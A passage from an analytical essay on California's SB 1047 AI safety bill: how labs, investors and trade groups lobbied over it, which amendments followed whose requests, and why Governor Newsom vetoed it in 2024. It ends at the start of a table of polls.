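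Google had also opposed the bill by 2 July, when Benzinga published *Meta, Google Slam California's AI Safety Bill* (2024). Like Meta, it warned of conflicting rules in different places. It told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. This claim was hard to reconcile with the European Union's new AI law, which was much broader.

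Microsoft was the quietest of the four. It had sent lawmakers a long letter by mid-August, and its code-sharing subsidiary, GitHub, hosted a town hall with Wiener where defenders of open source criticized the bill. The event also let him respond, so hosting it was not simply opposition.

The Markup found that the three companies' letters contained little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Google declined to comment on the protections, and Meta declined to make McKinley available. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety, thought the protections would have mattered. He alleged that Microsoft had released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the necessary approval, and said the bill would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The labs may have concentrated on the testing rules because it would have been awkward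 to argue publicly against letting employees tell the state about dangers.

### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, and copied Newsom and the members of the Assembly. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of developing the most powerful models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave two main reasons: chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, and a "patchwork of state laws" would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

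Kwon's first and stronger reason was that states would compete with federal agencies for the few specialists who can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He thought this work should go to agencies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the new U.S. AI Safety Institute. He proposed a smaller role for the states, which could regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring and help with building data centers and power plants.

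But federal agencies had little power to do what Kwon wanted. The White House commitments he cited were voluntary. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the AI Safety Institute, widen access to computing for research, and pay for AI education. None would have required a lab to test its models. At the June hearing, Wiener had told legislators that apart from its ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s. If he was right, leaving the matter to federal law meant having no binding rules for some years.

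Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was very nearly true. Kwon singled out the safety protocols and the state's power to enforce them, but only because a state would be in charge. Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged that the bill could be implemented, but Kwon did not say in the letter whether the requirements were workable.

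Kwon's letter did little to support a16z's position on open source. He wrote that federal authorities should settle the balance between open and closed models, which involved "complex trade-offs" connected with export controls and investment rules. a16z wanted the government to protect open release, while OpenAI kept its best models closed. The two companies were closer on startups. Kwon warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California and quoted Zoe Lofgren's prediction that companies might incorporate elsewhere.

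Five days later, OpenAI endorsed another California bill, AB 3211, as BTW Media reported. The bill dealt with labeling AI-generated content, which fits the role Kwon had proposed for the states. It would not have limited which models OpenAI could release.

### Musk, Anthropic and the labs' own employees

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August, the same day OpenAI endorsed AB 3211. He wrote that this was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass the bill because of the risk to the public, according to Fortune (2024). He also said he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years. TechCrunch noted in *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) that his own lab, xAI, would have had to comply despite his pledge to leave California.

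The bill would have applied to Elon Musk's competitors, including OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. That gave him a possible motive besides safety for supporting it, though it would not have exempted his own company, xAI. He also had a connection to one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI, as Fortune (2024) noted in July.

Anthropic took a different approach. It asked for amendments in July, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the company later wrote to Newsom without explicitly supporting or opposing the final bill.

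Many people who worked at the labs disagreed with their employers. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Improve the News covered the letter in *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support*. The signatories were a tiny share of the companies' staff, and the former employees had less to lose by signing, but some of them knew firsthand how labs test models. The investors had often presented the dispute as one between people who build AI and people who fear it, and the signatories belonged to both groups.

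### Labs and investors compared

Working out who entered first depends on whether associations count.

| 2024 | Labs and business associations | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| March | CalChamber's coalition and Chamber of Progress object | |
| May | The AI Alliance objects | |
| June | Meta writes to Wiener | a16z releases its podcast (6 June); Y Combinator releases its founders' letter (21 June) |
| By 2 July | Google opposes the bill | |
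| Early August | | a16z and the National Venture Capital Association write to legislators |
| By 12 August | Microsoft has written to lawmakers | |
| 21 August | OpenAI writes to Wiener | |
| September | CalChamber's coalition asks for a veto | The National Venture Capital Association signs the coalition's request and sends its own |

The associations began opposing the bill about three months before a16z's podcast, but no lab appears to have opposed it under its own name until after the podcast. At the hearing on 18 June, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin said that the bill was "all we've been hearing about for the last six months". She was exaggerating, since the bill was only four months old, but much of what she had heard must have come from people other than the investors.

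The labs' arguments overlapped heavily with the investors'. Only OpenAI came close to leaving the arguments about startups and prison to the investors. Its letter argued for federal law but did not defend open release. Meta defended both open models and startups, much as a16z did. The National Venture Capital Association warned of different rules in every state, as the labs did. Both groups also compared AI developers to manufacturers. Midha wrote about carmakers and Ng about electric motors, CalChamber imagined the maker of an engine, and Chamber of Progress quoted a writer's comparison to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist".

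Investors and associations repeatedly warned of prison, while OpenAI did not mention it. But the committee had agreed to remove the perjury provision six days before OpenAI wrote, so the omission is weak evidence of whether the company would have used the argument earlier. Meta and Google wrote while the provision was still in the bill, and the passages that the Washington Examiner and The Markup quote from their letters don't mention prison either.

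While a16z spent months rallying the public against the bill, the labs mostly wrote formal letters to officials. The main exception was Yann LeCun of Meta, who attacked the bill publicly.

One explanation is that investors publicly made arguments the labs preferred to make in private. The labs had reason to be discreet because Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised in Seoul in May to assess their most powerful models for severe risks, and Wiener kept reminding people that his bill would require roughly the same thing. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024), a Reuters article, discusses the apparent contradiction between the labs' promises and their opposition to the bill. Venture capitalists had made no such promise, so they could call the whole idea misguided.

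There is also some evidence of private lobbying. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with OpenAI "over the last several months", though the company had not published a position. The news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* named OpenAI among the critics Wiener was trying to appease. It appeared in the week of the committee's vote, several days before OpenAI's letter. Wiener said he had met with all the large labs.

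The labs also opposed the bill in public. Meta and Google put their objections in writing in early summer, around the time of Y Combinator's letter, and Meta took its case to a newspaper's editorial board. OpenAI emailed its letter to the press, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The labs' absence from the June hearing may have been ordinary practice, since companies often let associations testify for them in Sacramento. The investors lobbied in private as well. Ghaffary (2024) reported on 28 August that OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z all had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

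The idea fits Meta worst and OpenAI best, since OpenAI waited longest to speak publicly and was talking to Wiener's office in the meantime. But OpenAI may simply have waited to see the August amendments before deciding.

The labs probably had better access than the investors to Wiener, the bill's author. OpenAI had been in contact with his staff for months, while a16z and Y Combinator had sent him no detailed proposals by July. Google and Meta also seem to have outspent a16z on lobbying in Sacramento. The investors had better-documented connections to Newsom, through Ron Conway and probably Jason Kinney, though a lab's executives could have called him privately too.

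This evidence does not show that the two groups divided the work between them. The National Venture Capital Association signed the September letter, which shows that investors and large technology companies were cooperating through their associations by then. No public document shows a lab asking a16z or Y Combinator to speak on its behalf, and both firms had enough money at stake to campaign without being asked.

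## Who shaped the amendments?

Anthropic is the only large lab known to have given legislators detailed changes to SB 1047 that would win its support. Its letter of 23 July accounts for much of what changed in August, but Wiener had been revising the bill for four months by then. The print of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (2024), lists three rounds of amendments in four weeks. The change that helped startups most came on 5 June, one day before a16z released its podcast.

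### A minimum cost

The 5 June amendments dropped the test that covered any model likely to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and added the $100 million minimum cost. The April text would have applied to a startup that matched such a model for $5 million, but the June text would not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favored the bill, called the addition of a cost minimum "The Big Flip". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he complained that "industry lobbyists and hyperbolic false claims" had made Wiener feel bullied into the change, just after the Senate had passed the bill overwhelmingly. Wiener gave a milder explanation on 1 July, writing to a16z and Y Combinator that he had added the minimum to avoid including startups by accident. Both accounts could be true, since a legislator can share a concern and also feel pressured about it.

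Neither of them names the person who asked for $100 million. Founders had a chance to press Wiener at his town hall and roundtable around the end of May, and trade associations had been complaining since March. a16z's public campaign came too late to have caused the change. Investors may still have raised the matter privately. Wiener had contacted Y Combinator in 2023, and a16z partners were criticizing the bill by early June.

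The 5 June text also narrowed the shutdown duty. This was mainly a response to open-source developers, whom Wiener had promised more protection.

### The committee staff's version

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drafted the next round of amendments, which the legislature printed on 20 June. Their analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gives a reason for most of them, so the origin of this round is unusually clear.

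CalChamber had attacked the "limited duty exemption" because a developer had to vouch for a model before training it, when the model could not yet be tested. The staff agreed that the timing made little sense, but they responded by abolishing the exemption. CalChamber can't have wanted this, since every developer of a covered model would now have to assess its risks.

Several of their other amendments also made the bill stricter. Outside audits, previously optional, became compulsory from 2028. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After checking a dictionary, the staff decided that the word might only require a developer to try, so they replaced it with a plain prohibition. They also gave the Frontier Model Division new powers to accredit auditors and, from 2027, to change the compute thresholds. The division would act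 under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community.

The same round changed the rule on fine-tuning. Under the 5 June text, a modified copy stopped counting as a derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. The staff's version replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. This made little difference for a model trained with 10^26 operations, where the old limit was 2.5 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27 operations, the limit fell from 25 percent to 3 percent. The original developer would have been responsible for less of other people's work, and companies doing heavy fine-tuning would have become responsible sooner. Those companies would also no longer have needed to find out how much computing power the original developer had used. The analysis doesn't attribute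 this change to anyone.

The staff also rewrote the shutdown rule, which they called "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". They wanted developers to be able to comply through the hardware running a model, without building a switch into the model. Their wording accidentally left it unclear whether the rule still applied to original models outside a developer's control.

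Wiener had also promised the committee six other pieces of work, including restructuring enforcement, moving CalCompute into the state's university system, filling out the new board's structure, and refining the exemption for harmful information that was already public. He dealt with these four in August. He had made the promises three days before Y Combinator released its letter and five weeks before Anthropic sent its own.

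Other organizations had made their positions depend on amendments before Anthropic did. Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had registered as "support if amended" by 18 June. The software trade group BSA and California Life Sciences had registered as "oppose unless amended".

### Anthropic's July letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied Wiener. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if the legislature made all of the changes Anthropic proposed. It said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

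Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers of the largest models should have a written safety plan, tell the public honestly how they were following it, and have some incentive to make it work. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had applied it to two product launches. It thought this was a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

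Anthropic's main objection was to letting the state punish companies before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. The company argued that if the people who wrote a plan had trouble applying it, a new state office with no experience building AI models might easily require the wrong precautions.

Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Each developer would decide what to put in its safety plan. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company whose plan fell short of good practice would share liability if that shortcoming contributed to the harm, even if someone else misused the model.

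Anthropic disagreed with Midha and Ng, who had compared AI developers to makers of cars and electric motors. Anthropic accepted that reasoning for laptops, because a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using one to plan an attack. But it argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so should have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

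The proposal is weakest when a company doesn't believe in the danger. Anthropic wrote that skeptics could choose not to take precautions, "though they do so at their own peril". But a disaster would mostly harm other people, and a company might be unable to pay for one that killed thousands. The proposal also suited Anthropic financially, since Anthropic was one of the few companies that would have faced the penalties it wanted to limit.

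The letter went on to list specific changes. This table compares the main ones with the bill's final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | Adopted, but the agency could also lower the compute threshold, issue guidance and make rules for auditors |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: percentage penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
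| Make the quality of a safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Have companies publish a redacted safety plan instead of filing it with the division | Adopted, with full access for the attorney general on request |
| Hold a company responsible for fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million, plus the existing compute threshold |
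| Drop the rule requiring uniform prices for computing and models | Adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights as a penalty with secure storage | Partly adopted: the bill stopped naming deletion as a remedy |
| Expect less precise and repeatable test plans | Partly adopted: developers could specify tests later, but outsiders still had to be able to repeat them |
| Drop the checks on customers who rent large computing clusters | Rejected |
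| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | Rejected |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

In one respect, the final text's penalties were milder than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act against a company for lying about its safety plan even if nobody was in danger. Under the August amendments, the attorney general could have asked a judge to order such a company to comply, but could not have made it pay the bill's percentage penalty.

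### The August package

Wiener and the Appropriations Committee agreed on the last large set of amendments by 15 August, and LegiScan dates the amended text to 19 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the amendments item by item in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, but rarely says who wanted which change.

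Narrowing the penalties made the largest practical difference. Under the July text, a company that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model and released it untested would have risked a $15 million penalty even if nothing went wrong. Under the August text, the state could only have sued to make the company run the tests, unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. The existing Government Operations Agency would have handled the division's three main tasks: updating the compute threshold, writing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A company's yearly certificate became a "statement of compliance", which would have been subject to the ordinary California law on filing false documents with a public agency.

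The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." Under the original standard, a court would have judged the result, meaning whether a company's protocol gave enough assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the new standard, it would judge the company's conduct, which added less to existing law.

The amended bill required developers to record their tests before release, when they would have a model to test, rather than specify them before training. CalChamber, Midha and Engine had all objected to requiring judgments before training. Anthropic had added that developers couldn't sensibly describe every test in advance because training could take months.

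For people who adapt open-weight models, the amendments added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. Also under the amendments, if two companies fine-tuned the same model in turn, using 2 × 10^25 operations each, neither would become a developer, even though their combined total exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25. Calvin expected courts to deal with companies that split the work on purpose to avoid the law.

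Other amendments made the bill stricter. Companies had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, auditors faced binding rules and penalties for knowingly misrepresenting what they found, and the exemption for public information shrank to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin gave the example of a model that assembles bioweapon instructions from obscure virology papers. The papers are public, but most people could not find and combine them, so the exemption would not apply.

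### What the investors asked for

Neither a16z nor Y Combinator published anything like Anthropic's list. On 1 July Wiener complained that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from both firms and reminded them that there was still time to amend the bill. He also wrote that he appreciated many of a16z's substantive points.

a16z replied on 2 August, ten days after Anthropic's letter. Its fourteen pages set out objections under seven headings, and it asked Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the perjury provision. It offered to keep talking but did not suggest replacement wording for any clause. This is understandable if the firm believed that no state should regulate models at all, but it left Wiener to guess what would satisfy it.

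Even so, a16z found real flaws, and the legislature fixed some of them. The clearest case is the shutdown rule, where the final text closed the gap a16z had found in the July version. Calvin's overview doesn't mention this correction, and nobody has publicly explained where it came from. Wiener had his own reason to make the correction, because he had already described the rule to a16z that way.

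Changes in the final text also match two of a16z's other objections, one about public records requests and the other about the lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuning. Anthropic had asked for a fine-tuning minimum earlier and supplied the $10 million figure, so it has the better claim to that amendment.

The table below lists the main changes. "Strong" means a document or a statement by someone involved connects the request with the change, and "moderate" means the request came before the change and closely matches it.

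| Change | Date (2024) | Who asked | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent-performance test removed, $100 million minimum added | 5 June | Critics worried about startups; no known author of the figure | Strong on the reason, weak on who asked |
| Shutdown duty limited to machines under control | 5 June | Open-source developers | Moderate |
| Limited duty exemption abolished | 20 June | Committee staff, after CalChamber criticized it | Strong |
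| Fine-tuning threshold set at 3 × 10^25 operations | 20 June | Unknown; part of the committee's amendments | Weak |
| Frontier Model Division removed | August | Anthropic; a16z had objected to its discretion | Strong for Anthropic, weak for a16z |
| Perjury penalty removed | August | Context Fund's founder, Y Combinator, a16z, Anthropic; CalChamber had objected to criminal liability in March | Strong that many objected, weak on whose objection mattered most |
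| "Reasonable assurance" replaced by "reasonable care" | August | Anthropic; a16z had called the old phrase vague | Moderate |
| Penalties before harm narrowed | August | Anthropic; Wiener had promised the committee to revise enforcement | Strong |
| $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | August | Anthropic, then a16z | Moderate for Anthropic, weaker for a16z |
| Shutdown duty clearly limited to models a developer controls | August | a16z | Moderate |
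| CalCompute moved to the University of California | August | The privacy committee, in June | Strong |

### Would the changes have come anyway?

Anthropic's part in the August amendments is well documented. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes Wiener saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Pluribus News reported that he agreed to the changes after feedback from experts including Anthropic. *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the company with many of the changes, including some compromises that weakened the bill.

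It is harder to say why Wiener was willing to accept so much. One explanation is that pressure from the investors made him willing to accept Anthropic's text. Anthropic's letter to Wicks gives this some support. In it, the company said that the "broad opposition to the bill" came largely from provisions the bill did not need, and that many people reasonably feared the new division might harm startups. Anthropic was using this opposition, which a16z and Y Combinator had done a great deal to build, to argue for its own amendments.

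Pressure for the amendments also came from outside venture capital. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* describes the concessions as an effort to appease critics like OpenAI, Meta and Google, so a concession that pleased a16z might have been meant for Google.

The other explanation is that Wiener would have made the changes whatever the investors did. He had amended the bill repeatedly before most of them noticed it, and in June he had promised the privacy committee some of the August amendments. California's appropriations committees also routinely cut bills, and a new state office is an obvious cut. An early official text of the bill, published by CalMatters, would have let the office charge fees toward its costs, which somewhat weakens the financial argument for dropping it.

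This explanation fits CalCompute, the board and the information exemption well, but it fits the division and the perjury penalty less well. In June, the committee's staff gave the division more power and kept the perjury penalty. The legislature reversed both decisions within about two months, after Y Combinator's letter, a16z's website and letter, objections from Meta and Google, and Anthropic's proposal.

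The removal of the perjury penalty is the change that the investors' campaign most plausibly influenced. CalChamber had raised the issue of criminal liability in March, but the penalty stayed in the bill for another five months and was removed only after founders and investors had made prison their most memorable argument. Wiener thought the argument was false, but dropping the penalty barely weakened his bill and deprived its opponents of a slogan. Anthropic's advice that the penalty was unnecessary would have made the decision easier. This inference rests on timing, though, and nobody involved has said that the founders' letter was decisive.

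### Few opponents changed their minds

The investors did not treat the August amendments as a victory. SC Magazine reported that Casado called them "window dressing" on X and said they did not address the real criticisms. He had a point about the bill's core, since developers' main duties remained. But two weeks earlier, his firm had devoted a whole section of its letter to the perjury penalty, which the amendments removed. If he considered that change cosmetic, the threat of prison can't have been his main objection.

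Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made the same complaint more sharply. He told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed "more about optics than substance" and were meant to appease "a couple of leading AI companies" while doing little for universities and open-source developers. The evidence supports him on Anthropic's influence, but he was less fair about open source. The fine-tuning minimum helped people who adapt open models, though companies releasing very large ones still had to consider what others might do with them.

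Dean Ball, who had published an early attack on the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that his main criticisms still stood. He did not think the bill's supporters had shown that its costs were necessary. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the committee vote, and CalChamber's coalition kept lobbying against the bill.

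Some supporters of a strong law were unhappy for the opposite reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the day of the amendments "broke my heart", but in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* he still urged Newsom to sign the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wanted the bill to address training data, were harsher. They wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

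After the amendments, courts could still issue orders before any harm occurred, and a penalty did not require a catastrophe. Silicon Republic and a summary that Marcus quoted therefore overstated the change when they said the attorney general could not sue over negligent safety practices until after a catastrophe.

The amendments may have mattered more to legislators than to lobbyists. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the amendments might make the bill more likely to pass. Wicks said after her committee's vote that she and others were looking for guardrails that would not stifle innovation.

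Anthropic became more favorable to the bill but remained cautious. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

Amodei's main reason was that the bill would require every developer of a covered model to adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it. Several labs had published such plans, but others had none or were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He also expected the liability rules to encourage research into reducing risks, and thought companies like his could manage the burden.

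Amodei's remaining worries were about how the state would use its powers. Auditors would have judged whether a company was taking "reasonable care" under rules from a state agency, and he feared this could bring back the rigid supervision he had wanted to remove. The attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm occurred. The letter also repeated Anthropic's complaints about the customer checks, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections.

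On the same day, OpenAI told Wiener to leave the matter to the federal government. Amodei agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought serious misuse might become possible within one to three years. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, writing that they had underrated the danger of burdensome or illogical rules "until very late in the process".

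Anthropic later became more critical of SB 1047. When it endorsed Wiener's next AI safety bill in 2025, it wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", although Amodei's letter had described the safety plans that SB 1047 required as flexible.

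## Why did Newsom veto the bill?

SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September 2024, and he vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline. No record of his private conversations about it has become public. The evidence for his reasons consists of what he said beforehand, the message he sent with the veto, his record on other technology bills, and the accounts of people who lobbied him or watched him decide.

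### What Newsom said before he decided

Newsom was already wary of heavy AI regulation before a16z began its public campaign in June. In May, at a generative AI symposium he had requested, he said it was important to respond to people in the industry who wanted regulation, but warned against overregulating an industry so important to California, according to the news site Lookout. Trade associations had been complaining about the bill since March, so lobbyists may already have reached him, but founders and venture capitalists had barely started campaigning against it.

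Newsom said most about the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, where the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed him. Benioff is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), the fullest account, reports that Newsom wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness". He thought SB 1047 made this difficult because of its outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and added, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him calling some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He signed several of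 those bills, which targeted deceptive deepfakes, on stage.

He also worried about the state's lead in AI. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he told Benioff. But he hinted that people had probably overstated how much the bill would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more concerned about signing the wrong bills over several years. His prediction was much milder than that of a16z partner Midha, who had expected most startups to leave and open-source research to collapse.

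Newsom was speaking to a hall full of technology workers, and TechCrunch pointed out that he may have been playing to the crowd. In an interview at the same conference, he presented himself as undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had recently stood backstage at an AI event while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He said the decision on a bill like this depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. If he meant this literally, personal access to him would be extremely valuable. But he may have been half joking, and a governor whom both sides are still courting has good reason to sound open to persuasion.

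Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket took the Dreamforce remarks as a bad sign for the bill, and its chances there fell from 46 percent to 20 percent that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

### Four objections to the bill

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom made four main objections, two of them about size. He wanted regulators to look at a system's actual risks instead of the money and computing power that went into it. A range of opponents had already attacked the bill's thresholds. Y Combinator's founders had called the compute threshold arbitrary, and a16z had called the cost threshold largely meaningless. The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), argued that the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them.

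Like these opponents, Newsom objected to the thresholds, but for nearly the opposite reason. The investors feared that the bill would apply to small companies, while Newsom complained that it left out small models. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. Engine, the startup group, had made a fairly similar point in August when it predicted that cheaper models would become equally capable, but it was arguing against thresholds and didn't want the state to regulate the cheaper models too. The closest precedent for Newsom's argument came from the Assembly privacy committee's staff, who defended the bill in their analysis but warned that models below the threshold might one day be dangerous.

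Newsom's third objection was that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A small model might help run an electrical grid, for example, while a large one answers customers' questions.

This objection had the most support among the bill's opponents. CalChamber had been asking the state since March to regulate risky uses, and Midha wanted the law to target people who misuse models. Li had complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. The eight House Democrats told Newsom in August that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", Roll Call reported.

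This was a misleading description of SB 1047. A company that only used a large model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. Regulating models by use would also make it harder to prevent the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because a person can ask a general-purpose chatbot for help with a biological weapon outside any workplace the state can inspect, such as a hospital or power company.

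Finally, Newsom wanted rules to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he seems to have meant an evidence-based forecast of how quickly AI's abilities and risks will grow. On this point he was closest to Lofgren, who had told Wiener that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill. Meta had made a similar complaint in June about standards that did not exist yet.

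In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. Newsom's objection also had a practical weakness, because SB 1047 would have made developers test their largest models and record the results, providing much of the evidence that a forecast like this would need.

### What Newsom left out, and where he disagreed with opponents

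In his veto message, Newsom did not mention jail, and the final bill had no perjury provision. He also did not predict that the bill would ruin startups or end open-weight models, although he had raised open source with Benioff twelve days earlier. The closest he came was a warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He may have thought that the August amendments had dealt with these problems, or he may never have believed the claims. He may also have believed them but not wanted to sound like the industry.

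Newsom rejected one of the opponents' main arguments. OpenAI and Lofgren both wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised his decision and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, without mentioning their disagreement.

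Newsom also disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve". He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted", which was the core of Wiener's bill. a16z can't have welcomed these passages, since it had argued in August that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states, and its partners opposed any liability for developing a model.

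### What the shared wording proves

Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" (House Science Committee Democrats). Newsom's veto message uses the same eight-word phrase to describe guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was writing. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence, so whoever drafted the message had probably read Lofgren's letter or a later text that borrowed from it. At Dreamforce, Newsom also contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, in language similar to that of the House Democrats' August letter to him.

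Other similarities prove very little. Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned", as Pelosi had. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the trade groups SIIA and CTA, used the same word, and the headline of Li's article had "well-intended". Calling a bill well-intentioned is a standard courtesy in American politics before asking for its defeat. Newsom and Lofgren both used the phrase "still in its infancy", but people often say that about new technologies.

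Even the eight-word match shows only what the drafter had read. A governor's staff usually write a veto message after he has decided, or nearly decided, and they look for the most respectable reasons available. They could have taken Lofgren's phrase to justify a decision Newsom had made on other grounds.

According to a popular theory, argued in *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, a16z's talking points passed to Li, then to members of Congress, and finally to Pelosi. If so, one might expect them in the veto message as well. But Newsom seems to have taken from Lofgren's letter her demand for evidence, which was the part least like a16z's case. His message leaves out the parts that did resemble it, on kill switches and open models.

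### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Their task was to analyze the most advanced models, their likely development and their risks (Office of the Governor of California, 2024, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*). In a podcast interview, Wiener later described the group as two opponents of his bill and one person more sympathetic to it (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*).

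Mowshowitz took Li's appointment, together with Newsom's interest in regulating uses of AI, as a sign that "a16z did get to Newsom in the end". A simpler explanation is that Newsom chose people he knew. His 2023 executive order on AI had already set up a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley, where Li and Chayes worked, and Li had interviewed him on stage earlier in 2024. a16z's investment in Li's company gave critics a fair reason to question her independence, but it doesn't show that the firm influenced the choice.

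On the same day, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency office to study how AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. The office was already examining the energy sector with AI companies, and Newsom told it to study water systems next and then communications. So he was willing to have the state work on catastrophic risks, at least where this put no new duties on developers.

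### What the polls imply

Most polls found large majorities for SB 1047, and the exception came from an opponent.

| Poll | How it put the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
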